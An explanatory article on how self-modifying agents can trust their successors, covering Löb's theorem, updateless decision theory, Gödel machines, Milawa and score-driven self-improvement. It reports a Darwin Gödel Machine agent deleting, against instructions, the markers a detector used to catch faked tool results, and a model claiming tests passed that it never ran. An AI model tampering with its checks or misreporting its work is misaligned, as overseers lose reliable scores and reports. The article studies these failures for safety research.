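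The new program also accepts every successor that the original would have accepted, and it accepts the original, which couldn't accept itself. One reader worried that the new definition, which refers to itself, might have many incompatible versions, so that programs using different ones would reject each other. The reader later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the versions are provably equivalent.

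The new standard is weaker than the designer's original one because it guarantees what the designer wants only if *T* is sound. The program can prove that every successor it accepts will come with a proof, but it can't prove that every successor will take the chocolate without the added assumption that *T* is sound. If *T* were unsound, it might "prove" that a successor was good even though that successor refused the chocolate, and the program would accept it.

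Small changes also defeat the method. For example, a program might accept a successor when it finds a proof *that a proof exists* that the successor is good. Anyone who trusts *T* should accept this program, but the new program rejects it because it can't infer that a proof exists from a proof that one exists. The post calls its solution brittle and specific to the problem, and credits the basic idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

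Both case-by-case approaches avoid the need for one finite proof that certifies proofs of every length. They also keep a single system that never gets weaker, unlike the countdown from T₁₀₀. But both leave the question of whether the system is sound to someone outside it.

### Other grounds for trusting a system

Even if Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove its own consistency, the proof would give a doubter very little reason to believe it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

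Mathematicians have other grounds for their confidence in PA. They think they understand what the whole numbers are and can see that the axioms are true of them. They have used the axioms for more than a century without finding a contradiction. They also have proofs from outside the system, such as Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent, which uses a principle about infinite orderings that PA can't prove. Anyone who relies on this proof has to accept the principle, and Yudkowsky thinks that one sufficiently strong principle of this kind is the only mathematical assumption anyone needs to take on trust. None of these grounds conflicts with Löb's theorem, which only prevents a sound system from proving, in general and in advance, that whatever it proves is true.

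An agent could also accept less than proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. A reader of the chocolate post suggested accepting a small risk in each generation, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. If the chance of a refusal is at most half a per cent in the first generation, and that limit halves with each generation, the total risk over all generations stays below 1 per cent. The reply was that the agent would then need a reason to think its probabilities about safety were sensible. The best candidate offered in the reply was logical inductors, but their guarantees allow bad probabilities on any finite number of days.

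## Can an agent have reason to leave its later choices alone?

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is safe, because it can compare what it expects from leaving the successor alone with what it expects from changing something. Demski and colleagues use this comparison to define trust, so that an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify it. Their definition is relative to a list of possible changes, because an agent that would never alter its goals may still want to replace a slow sorting routine.

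The same definition applies between different agents. A person may want to override an AI system's decisions or leave them alone, and an AI system may or may not want to interfere when people decide to shut it down.

### From proof to expected value

Armstrong made his observation about Löb's theorem and probabilistic reasoning in 2013. One difference between proof and probability is in the joining rule used in Löb's proof, which lets a system chain proofs together without losing certainty. But a reasoner who assigns probability 0.9 to X and 0.9 to "if X then Y" may assign Y a probability as low as 0.8, and the loss can grow with each further step.

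Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, he explains that results about probabilities seem strong enough and rely on less suspicious-looking solutions. He also thinks expected value describes agents better. He would rather prove that a whole system has and will keep certain safety properties than have an agent try to prove each action safe. He still thinks reasoning like Löb's may help explain how agents cooperate.

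One drawback of giving up proof is that an agent that maximises expected value will accept some chance of disaster if it expects enough in return, whereas the proof-based agent would hand over only to a successor it could prove safe.

The word "tiling" compares a property that persists in an agent to a tile that repeats across a floor. A property rarely tiles by itself. Suppose an AI system asks permission before deleting files because it expects people to know which files matter. If it stops expecting this, it may have no reason to keep asking. To argue that the safeguard will last, one must therefore also show that the expectation will last, along with whatever else the argument relies on. This is why Demski and colleagues usually study whole designs for agents instead of single safeguards.

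### Agents that would rather be different

Some agents have good reason to change their later choices. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an opaque box holds $1 million only if the experimenter predicted that the player would take it alone and leave a visible $1,000. According to causal decision theory, a player should choose the act with the best effects. Once the experimenter has set up the boxes, taking both always gains an extra $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both. The experimenter foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the player gets only $1,000. If he could rewire himself before the prediction to take only the opaque box, his own theory would favor doing so, even though he would then stop following it, because the change would cause the experimenter to put $1 million in the box.

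Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to doing in its present situation, before it knew that situation would arise. It answers using its original probabilities, whatever it has seen since. It can still respond to what it sees, because it can commit to "take an umbrella if it is raining" before looking outside.

A standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). After seeing heads, an agent that updates its probabilities sees paying as a pure loss and refuses. If it could have rewired itself before the toss,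 it would have made itself pay, whereas an updateless agent pays without rewiring.

### Two buttons

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time. On seeing *o*, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

E(u | "I do a when I see o"),

where *u* is how well things turn out by the agent's own standards and E is the expected value under its original probabilities.

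*Understanding Trust* illustrates a weakness of this rule. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. She then erases its memory of the press, tells it this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. She pays $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these terms throughout.

Suppose the agent gives its other press a probability *p* of being green, whichever button it presses now. Pressing green has an expected value of 10*p* dollars and pressing red 5(1 − *p*), so the agent prefers red whenever *p* is below 1/3. If *p* is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4. If *p* is this low on both turns, the agent presses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10, even though neither press is a mistake given what it believes about the other.

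Suppose the agent can also use its first turn to press green and rewire itself to press green on the second. This option is worth $10, while its best ordinary act is worth $4, so it would pay up to $6 to have its later choice taken away. The problem arises because the agent can tell the turns apart and so makes two separate decisions. If the turns looked identical to it, one decision would settle both presses, and it would choose green.

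Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole plan at once, listing an act for every situation the agent might face. With two buttons and two turns, there are four plans. Pressing green both times is worth the most, so the agent does that and gains nothing by rewiring itself.

### Two theorems that assume too much

Demski and colleagues prove three main theorems about when updateless agents trust themselves. They present them as mathematical sketches to develop further.

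The first concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes only Policy Fairness, meaning that plans leading to the same outward behaviour are worth the same. An agent's payoff may depend on what it does, but not on whether its code is in Python or C++. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then behave as if it had. The two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers the one that involves self-modification.

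Fairness may fail for real AI systems. If developers inspect how a system reasons and retrain it when they dislike what they find, the system could gain by changing its reasoning even if its behavior stayed exactly the same. But some assumption like fairness seems unavoidable, because any agent would have a reason to change if it were punished for staying as it is.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying even when fairness holds. The agent works out everything it will ever do in a single computation, so it never has to trust a choice it can't predict, and the theorem doesn't meet the Vingean principle. Planning everything in advance is also impractical, because an agent with only 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million plans to compare.

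The second theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which leaves each later choice until it arises. The theorem keeps Policy Fairness and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which requires that if a plan is at least as good as the one the agent actually follows, each act in that plan also looks at least as good as the act the agent takes in that situation. The button agent at *p* = 0.2 violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better plan but each green press looks worse than red.

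Suppose an agent that meets both assumptions strictly preferred to rewire itself. Fairness implies that an ordinary plan with the same outward behaviour would be just as good as the agent's actual plan. Coordination implies that the ordinary act in that plan would then look at least as good as rewiring, which contradicts the supposition. The proof is valid, but it assumes almost everything that needed explaining. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

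### Trusting a choice without knowing it

The third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0, but here the agent reasons about how it will decide. Suppose it will choose one of 1,000 investments on Tuesday. On Monday it can either wait or rewire itself to buy number 300 while appearing to wait. By its probabilities, number 300 has an expected return of $60, and number 412 has the highest, $80. On Monday the agent doesn't know which investment it will choose.

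The theorem considers only self-modifying acts that change exactly one choice in another situation and can't force the agent to modify itself again. The proof shows that such an act is worth no more than waiting.

1. Rewiring for number 300 is worth the same as waiting would be if the agent were going to choose number 300 anyway, which is $60. This is *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a choice is worth the same whether or not the agent forced it on itself.
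2. That is no more than the value of the best combination of an ordinary act on Monday and a choice on Tuesday. Here the best combination is waiting and then buying number 412, for $80.
3. Suppose the agent considers waiting and then making "the choice that belongs to the best combination", without being told which choice that is. It must expect at least $80. This is *Faith in Joint Argmax*, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.
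4. The agent is certain that this choice is also the one it rates highest when it considers Tuesday's choice alone. This is *Action Coordination*. The button agent at 0.2 fails here, because the best combination includes green but red looks better alone.
5. The agent is certain that on Tuesday it will make whichever choice it rates highest. This is *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*. The description in step 3 therefore tells it nothing it didn't already believe, and it must expect at least $80 from simply waiting.

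The same argument works for any other permitted rewiring. The agent's reason for trusting Tuesday's choice is that it knows what kind of rule will make that choice. It doesn't have to work out that it will buy number 412.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewiring. An agent that finds waiting and rewiring equally good might still rewire itself, and a small reward for rewiring could make it prefer to do so.

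### How much faith the proof needs

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Suppose that on Monday the agent expects only $75 from whatever it will choose on Tuesday, because it isn't sure how good the best investment is. If the rewiring would force it to choose number 412, which it values at $80, it would prefer that to waiting. Ruling this out requires assuming that the agent values its later choice as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

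In the button example, the assumptions go further and require the agent to know how it will act. The best combination of presses is worth $10, so the agent must expect at least $10 from its best single press. But it can get at most $10, and only if both presses are green. It must therefore be certain that if it presses green now, its other press will be green too. The theorem explains why an agent with that certainty wouldn't rewire itself, but not how the agent could become certain.

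An agent can also pass this test by being overconfident. If it expected $200 from Tuesday's choice, it would easily satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax, even though no investment is worth more than $80 by its own probabilities.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to paradox. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues avoids the contradictions, but no practical computer could run it. Another approach uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that agents with such devices could foresee one another's actions in detail, so they would not face the Vingean problem, but any agent we could build still would.

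Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the limit of one changed choice considerably, though some limit will probably remain for agents that learn. An agent could not learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because most of the consequences would always be in the future.

### Notes to a later self

"Understanding Trust" treats self-modification as a separate class of acts that always work as intended. In a follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust" (2025), Demski allows that any act might disrupt the agent's later computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that wades through a stream may short-circuit itself without choosing to modify itself. He considers the follow-up an incremental improvement.

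The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested after a talk by Demski that the agent might pass information between its separate choices. This could help in the button example. Suppose that after the first press the agent leaves itself a truthful note of which button it pressed. If the note records green, pressing green again earns $10 and pressing red earns nothing, so the agent presses green. The agent knows this on its first turn, so it presses green then too. It gets $10 and has no reason to rewire itself.

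The theorem was harder to prove than this example suggests. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recalls that his first informal proof was wrong and that he discarded several drafts of a formal one. He also used the work to test how much the AI model Claude 4 could help with the details.

### When thinking changes the beliefs

An updateless agent evaluates its acts by its original probabilities, so it needs good ones. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that such an agent works well when its original probabilities give its situation a high chance, but that in some senses it doesn't learn. This is a serious problem for an agent with computational uncertainty, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and an agent that always deferred to them would be relying on beliefs it formed before it had thought.

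A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests what the agent should do instead. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally probable, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor pays on tails according to what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same tosses, the best plan is to pay the $10 only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. Above that, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 11/12, so the agent should refuse.

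If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay, because the coin is fair on average. An updateless agent therefore acts as if it had learned from evidence when that is a good plan according to its original probabilities. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of their own thinking the same way, so that bad early beliefs do less damage.

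That requires something to count as an observation. When the user found that 17 divides 323, her beliefs changed although she had observed nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating an agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. But on any given day a logical inductor has set sensible prices for only finitely many claims, and a claim that lists all those prices is longer than any of them, so it isn't among them.

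Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal, Bayesian logical induction, fills this gap. It keeps the market's prices for short claims, apart from a little rounding, and adds prices for the long claims that describe whole price lists. It chooses these so that

today's price of X = the average of tomorrow's possible prices of X, weighted by today's probability of each price list.

For instance, a price of 0.3 today fits a one-quarter chance that tomorrow's price will be 0.9 and a three-quarters chance that it will be 0.1. Learning tomorrow's price list is then an ordinary Bayesian update, and an updateless agent can treat the list as an observation.

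The proposal also stipulates that if the inductor supposes only that a later price list gives X a certain price, it gives X that same price today. The inductor therefore endorses its later beliefs by construction. This makes its beliefs coherent, but it isn't evidence that the later beliefs will be better.

The conditions also allow a strange solution in which the inductor is certain that its prices will never change. Today's price then trivially equals the price it expects tomorrow, and the inductor gave probability zero to every change that actually happens. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying and think the long claims need further constraints. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction, but nobody has yet published a theorem that combines such agents with a satisfactory updateless theory.

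### Replacing faith with feedback

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the requirement that the agent know the value of a choice it hasn't yet worked out. Its first result is that if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then it prefers any rewiring to leaving that choice alone by at most ε. The agent that expected $75 instead of $80 would pay at most $5 to force Tuesday's choice. The error doesn't grow, because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once.

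The next step is to shrink ε through experience. The agent faces the same kind of decision many times and sees how well each combination of choices turns out. This step uses a model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in which an agent tests rival recommendations and records whether following them leads to the promised results. Under suitable conditions, the average error over all rounds shrinks towards zero, and so does the agent's average preference for rewiring itself. The agent's trust in its later choices then rests partly on a track record.

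An agent's average error can be small even if it occasionally makes large errors. Suppose the agent undervalues its later choice by $5 on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and makes no error otherwise. After 10,000 rounds, its average error is a quarter of a cent. Yet on each of those five rounds it might still prefer to rewire itself, and it would need to do so only once for the change to be permanent.

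The result also depends on demanding conditions. One version assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other, and that one act is best whatever the other choice is. The button example does not meet the second condition, since green is best only if the other press is green. A weaker version requires only that the act the agent settles on be best whatever the other choice is. The button example does not meet this condition either, and an agent that does meet it may still miss the best overall outcome.

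A third version drops these conditions but commits the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary acts, in a share of rounds that approaches zero. The button agent would eventually try green twice, discover that it pays $10, and settle on it. The agent can learn the value of an irreversible rewiring without carrying it out, by trying the combination of ordinary acts that looks the same from outside. But some combinations may be disastrous the first time the agent tries them. The method also assumes that each combination's average payoff stays the same, and it can't help with a decision that comes up only once.

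These proofs need independent checking, because they appear on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, with no sign of peer review. They also don't cover the case where the successor runs its own logical inductor, since the argument depends on both selves using the same prices.

### Stable but wrong

All these theorems measure value by the agent's own goals and probabilities. Two agents with opposite goals could both satisfy the theorems' conditions, and each would then leave its later self alone. If a system's goals are harmful, its stability makes matters worse, because the system has no reason, by its own measure, to correct them.

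An agent can also be stable because it can't see its own mistake. The Bayesian with two false hypotheses about a fair coin assigns zero probability to the coin being fair. She therefore sees no benefit in making her later self consider that possibility, and she leaves her method alone.

The proof of the third theorem depends on the earlier and later selves sharing the same goals and probabilities, and on the earlier self knowing how the later one decides, so a person who relies on an AI system can't simply apply the theorem. She would need reason to think that the system pursues her goals, and that its choices are at least as good as the best she could impose on it. On his MATS page, Demski describes an agent trusting itself as the simpler case, though already difficult. He has since set aside perfecting decision theory to study two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and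 philosophical progress and the other AI progress. According to MATS, he wants to know when the first should trust the second.

Changes that an agent prefers can be as harmful as mistakes it leaves in place. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang and two colleagues (2025) show that changes that are rational by a self-modifying agent's own measure of utility can leave it unable to learn tasks it could have learned before. They argue that safe self-modification depends on limiting the agent's capacity, roughly the range of patterns its model can fit. In simulations, they compared agents that made destructive changes in pursuit of utility with agents whose changes had to pass two tests designed to keep tasks learnable.

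## What do programs that rewrite themselves rely on?

A program that rewrites itself needs a test to decide which changes to adopt. Designers have used proofs, benchmark scores and statistical certificates. The choice of test determines whether people who rely on the rewritten program trust it because they have reasons to think it should work or because of its track record.

### A machine that waits for a proof

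*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function *u*. The utility is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

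The proof searcher produces possible rewrites together with proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite when it has proved that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program).

If the machine keeps running the present program, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. A rewrite that doubled this rate but ended the search would earn 200 units. If ten more hours of searching would turn up a rewrite that earns five units an hour, the machine should wait, because waiting would earn 10 + 450 = 460 units. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows, which says that any rewrite that meets the condition is better than waiting for another one.

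The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true, because a consistent system can prove false statements. For instance, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A Gödel machine with a false axiom about its environment could similarly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

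The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the current one. Schmidhuber argues that it therefore won't replace its goals with ones that would give it huge unearned rewards.

The Gödel machine remains theoretical, mainly because useful proofs about real learning systems are so hard to get. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a program that writes software. The tool could help, but it might also worsen the performance of a language model trained to use different tools. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that the machine can still prove things under uncertainty, since its axioms can include probabilities. It could even use a track record, by proving that a rewrite has higher expected utility given the results so far. But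 the proof would have to start from a model of the learning system, and we don't have one that is accurate enough.

The search would also take far too long. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions, and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 30 instructions long. That program's share is 10⁻³⁰. If the program needs a million steps, the search will take about 10³⁶, or more than 30 billion years on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, even one as large as 10³⁰. The machine could remove much of the delay by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to find its first proof with the original, slow searcher.

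Löb's theorem also seems to make it hard for the machine to justify speeding up its own search for proofs. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove that it should double the speed of part of its proof searcher, but finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. To prove in general that they are, the machine would have to prove that whatever its axioms prove useful really is useful, which is the Löbian obstacle again.

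### A proof checker that installs its successor

Milawa is a working program that replaces part of itself based on a proof. Davis (2009) presented it in his doctoral dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*. Milawa's first proof checker, A, accepts only very small steps. It is part of a core of about 2,000 lines of code, which is short enough for people to read and judge. But a proof of anything interesting in such small steps would be extremely long.

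Davis therefore wrote a series of further checkers, B, C and so on, each of which accepts larger steps. Before Milawa starts to use B, A must check a proof that

if B accepts a proof of X, then A's rules also allow a proof of X.

B then checks the corresponding proof about C, and so on up to a full theorem prover that can search for proofs as well as check them. Davis used this last program to find the proofs about B, C and the others and write them out in a form A can check. The proofs contain about 13,000 theorems and take up eight gigabytes. A checks every line of the proofs about B, whichever program wrote them, so the method isn't circular.

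For example, suppose B's only addition is that it can turn "P or Q" into "Q or P" in one step, which takes A four steps. We can turn any proof that B accepts into one that A accepts by replacing each swap with those four steps. To prove this, we only have to show that the replacement always works, without listing every proof B might accept. The reductions in length multiply over a series of checkers. If one step in each checker replaces ten in the previous one, then one step in the seventh checker, counting A as the first, replaces a million of A's.

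Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't have to infer X from "A's rules allow a proof of X", which is the step Löb's theorem concerns. It only has to show that if B accepts a proof of X, then A's rules allow a proof of X, which is a claim about converting one text into another. That is enough for a program whose job is to report what is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent needs more, because it has to conclude that an action is safe and not just that a proof of its safety exists.

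Milawa still relies on A's soundness without proving it. Once A has accepted the proof about B, Milawa switches to B as if the claim about B were true. If A's axioms were consistent but false, A might accept a proof that B is trustworthy when B isn't. Davis built the switching rule into the program, and people who consider it safe are assuming that A is sound.

Davis says that to trust a proof checked by a computer, we have to guard against computer errors, have confidence in the logic, and believe that the program accepts only theorems. The chain from A to the last prover establishes only that the later checkers accept nothing that A's rules don't allow. Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, therefore used another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core follows the logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about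 the software that runs Milawa's code, down to the processor's instructions. Davis and Myreen (2015), in a longer paper with the same title, describe the result as the most comprehensive evidence so far that a theorem prover is sound. The evidence had to come from outside Milawa because, by Gödel's theorem, Milawa couldn't have proved its own logic sound unless that logic was inconsistent.

Milawa's method can't give a program new logical strength. Every theorem the last prover can prove was already provable by A's rules, though perhaps only in a proof too long to write down. The method would suit a user who wants her factoring program to give the same answers sooner. It doesn't help with a change meant to give different and better answers, such as a new way of diagnosing software faults.

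### Test scores in place of proof

Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had built simpler learners that relied on their track record, undoing changes to themselves unless rewards had come faster afterwards. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the rewriting, stays fixed, and the agents rewrite the code around it, which contains their tools and working methods. A better coding agent should also be better at editing its own code, so the system treats a higher score on coding tasks as a sign that an agent will be better at improving itself.

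A run starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to create a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. To save money, the system first tests every new agent on ten tasks, then adds more for the promising ones, up to 200.

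After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Luck could explain the difference. An agent with a true success rate of 30.7 per cent will typically score within about 6.5 points of that on 50 tasks, and choosing the top scorer favours agents that happened to do well.

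The changes that succeeded were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to use another model to choose the best attempt.

Two control runs tested which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents couldn't help with further rewriting. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version instead of an archive, and one bad change then made further progress harder. Both controls finished with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks.

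The archive helped because the system did not require every change to be an improvement. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two changes that lowered the score. A rule that accepted only improvements over the parent would have rejected both.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents in settings not used to select them. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, with the score rising from 20 to 24.5 per cent. If that test used 200 tasks, as the one with the newer model did, a gain this small could easily be luck.

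### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, although it hadn't run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool instead of using one.

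Each agent's score was averaged over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points. One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, for example by deleting reports of tool use that hadn't happened. Another reached 2 after only two changes because it had removed, against its instructions, the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for. The model could still invent results without the detector catching them.

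The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they report that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see it. But the detector depended on markers in code that the agents could edit. A reader could see that the markers were gone by comparing the old and new code, but not by looking at the score. The cheating agent outscored the honest one, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the cheating agent.

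### A hundred changes in a row

Even an accurate test makes occasional mistakes, and these add up when a program changes itself many times. Suppose each change it adopts has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 changes is harmful is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The chance that an adopted change is bad can be much higher than the test's error rate. Suppose the program tests 1,000 proposals, and only 20 are real improvements. If it adopts all 20 and wrongly adopts 1 per cent of the other 980, it makes about 30 changes, and about a third of them don't help. To limit the total risk, we have to count every proposal the program tests, including those it rejects.

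Wu and colleagues do this with an error budget. Their system can take proposals from any source. It freezes the proposed version, sets a limit αₖ on the chance of wrongly adopting it, and only then compares it with the present version on fresh test cases. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if all the limits add up to 5 per cent, the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the score is at most 5 per cent, even if the attempts aren't independent.

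For 100 attempts, each could have a limit of 0.05 per cent. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the limits can shrink according to

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which gives 2.5 per cent for the first attempt, 0.83 for the second and 0.42 for the third. After *k* attempts the system has used up 5 × k/(k + 1) per cent, which never quite reaches 5.

By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test, the stricter limits only about double the number of test cases needed by the hundredth attempt. On the first attempt, about 59,000 cases are enough for a 90 per cent chance of confirming an improvement of two percentage points. On the hundredth, the limit is about 5,000 times stricter, and about 126,000 cases are enough. The size of the improvement matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of cases needed. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks for each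 agent during its search. Better tests need fewer cases than this formula gives, but none could reliably confirm a two-point improvement with 200.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program had to choose how finely to divide up a numerical calculation, and they ran it 2,000 times for 40 rounds each. When it adopted whatever looked better on eight test cases, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the program solved 77.7 per cent of its tasks instead of 75.8, but it needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule allowed a 5 per cent error on every attempt, with no overall budget. It also avoided unhelpful changes in every run, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget did.

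The error budget made more difference in simulations with noisier results, where it reduced the share of runs with a bad change from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Yet nearly all the changes it kept out had no effect, and the program ended up worse off in all four settings because the budget also rejected more of the useful changes. This supports an error budget mainly where a single bad change could do serious harm.

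Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The system adopted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 random draws from a set of images reserved for confirmation. It rejected the next proposal, which had scored 0.4 points higher on the images used to select it but showed no gain on the reserved ones.

An error budget may eventually stop a program from improving. As the limits shrink, the program needs stronger and stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from one attempt has a fixed upper limit, the program will almost certainly adopt only finitely many changes. A developer can avoid this by collecting more evidence as time goes on. Starting a new budget whenever the old one runs low would also allow further changes, but the original 5 per cent guarantee would no longer hold.

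A looser rule, that a change must not make the program much worse, lets small losses accumulate. If each change can reduce performance by up to 1 per cent, 50 changes that all pass can reduce it to 61 per cent of its original level. Statisticians call this bio-creep, and Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it in 2021 for software that makes medical predictions. Their work anticipated some of the guarantees that Wu and colleagues apply to self-improving programs.

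Others have since built on these guarantees. Wu and colleagues describe Sengupta's SEA (July 2026), which puts a similar error budget inside a larger design for agents but does not prove that the combination is safe. *Safe Harness Self-Evolution* (September 2026), by Cai and colleagues, distinguishes between a program that stops improving because it no longer produces good changes and one that produces them but lacks the resources to confirm them. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the evolutionary approach to coding agents.

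### What the program must not be able to change

None of these guarantees covers harm that the tests don't measure. Suppose one in 100 changes that improve the score also damages something unscored, such as the program's honesty about its mistakes. After 100 adopted changes, the chance that at least one has done such damage is again 63 per cent, even if every change really improved the score. Collecting more test results would make the improvement in score more certain but wouldn't reduce this risk.

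The agent that removed its markers shows that a program can also interfere with the test. With a larger sample, its perfect score would have looked even more convincing. Wu and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, so their guarantee holds only if the program can't alter the scoring, the test data or the record of how much budget it has spent. A change to any of these needs a separate justification.

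The designs differ in how much they protect from the program.

| Design | What a change must pass | What the program can't rewrite | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A proof that switching now beats waiting | Only its clock and incoming data | The initial axioms, the utility function and the hardware |
| Milawa | A proof that the old rules allow whatever the new checker accepts | What counts as provable | The logic, the first checker and the system that runs it |
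| Darwin Gödel Machine | The new agent must run and still be able to edit code; higher scorers get more descendants | The language model, the benchmark and the way of choosing parents | That the score measures what people want |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Evidence of a higher score, within an error budget | The scoring, the test data and the budget record | That the score measures what people want, and that the test cases resemble real use |

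The Gödel machine protects the least of its own code from rewriting, because its proofs are supposed to cover even changes to the proof searcher. Its initial axioms are especially important as a result, since if one is false, the machine may replace the parts that could have revealed the mistake. A program that relies on scores needs a judge outside its control, because it could otherwise raise its score by changing the judge instead of getting better.

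### What developers measure

AI developers already use their models to help build and improve other models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, tried to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in smaller models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and testing them. Claude was changing other models, not itself, but a developer could use the same process on a later version of Claude.

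Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have been 53 per cent. Claude therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmarks. A method also failed if it clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

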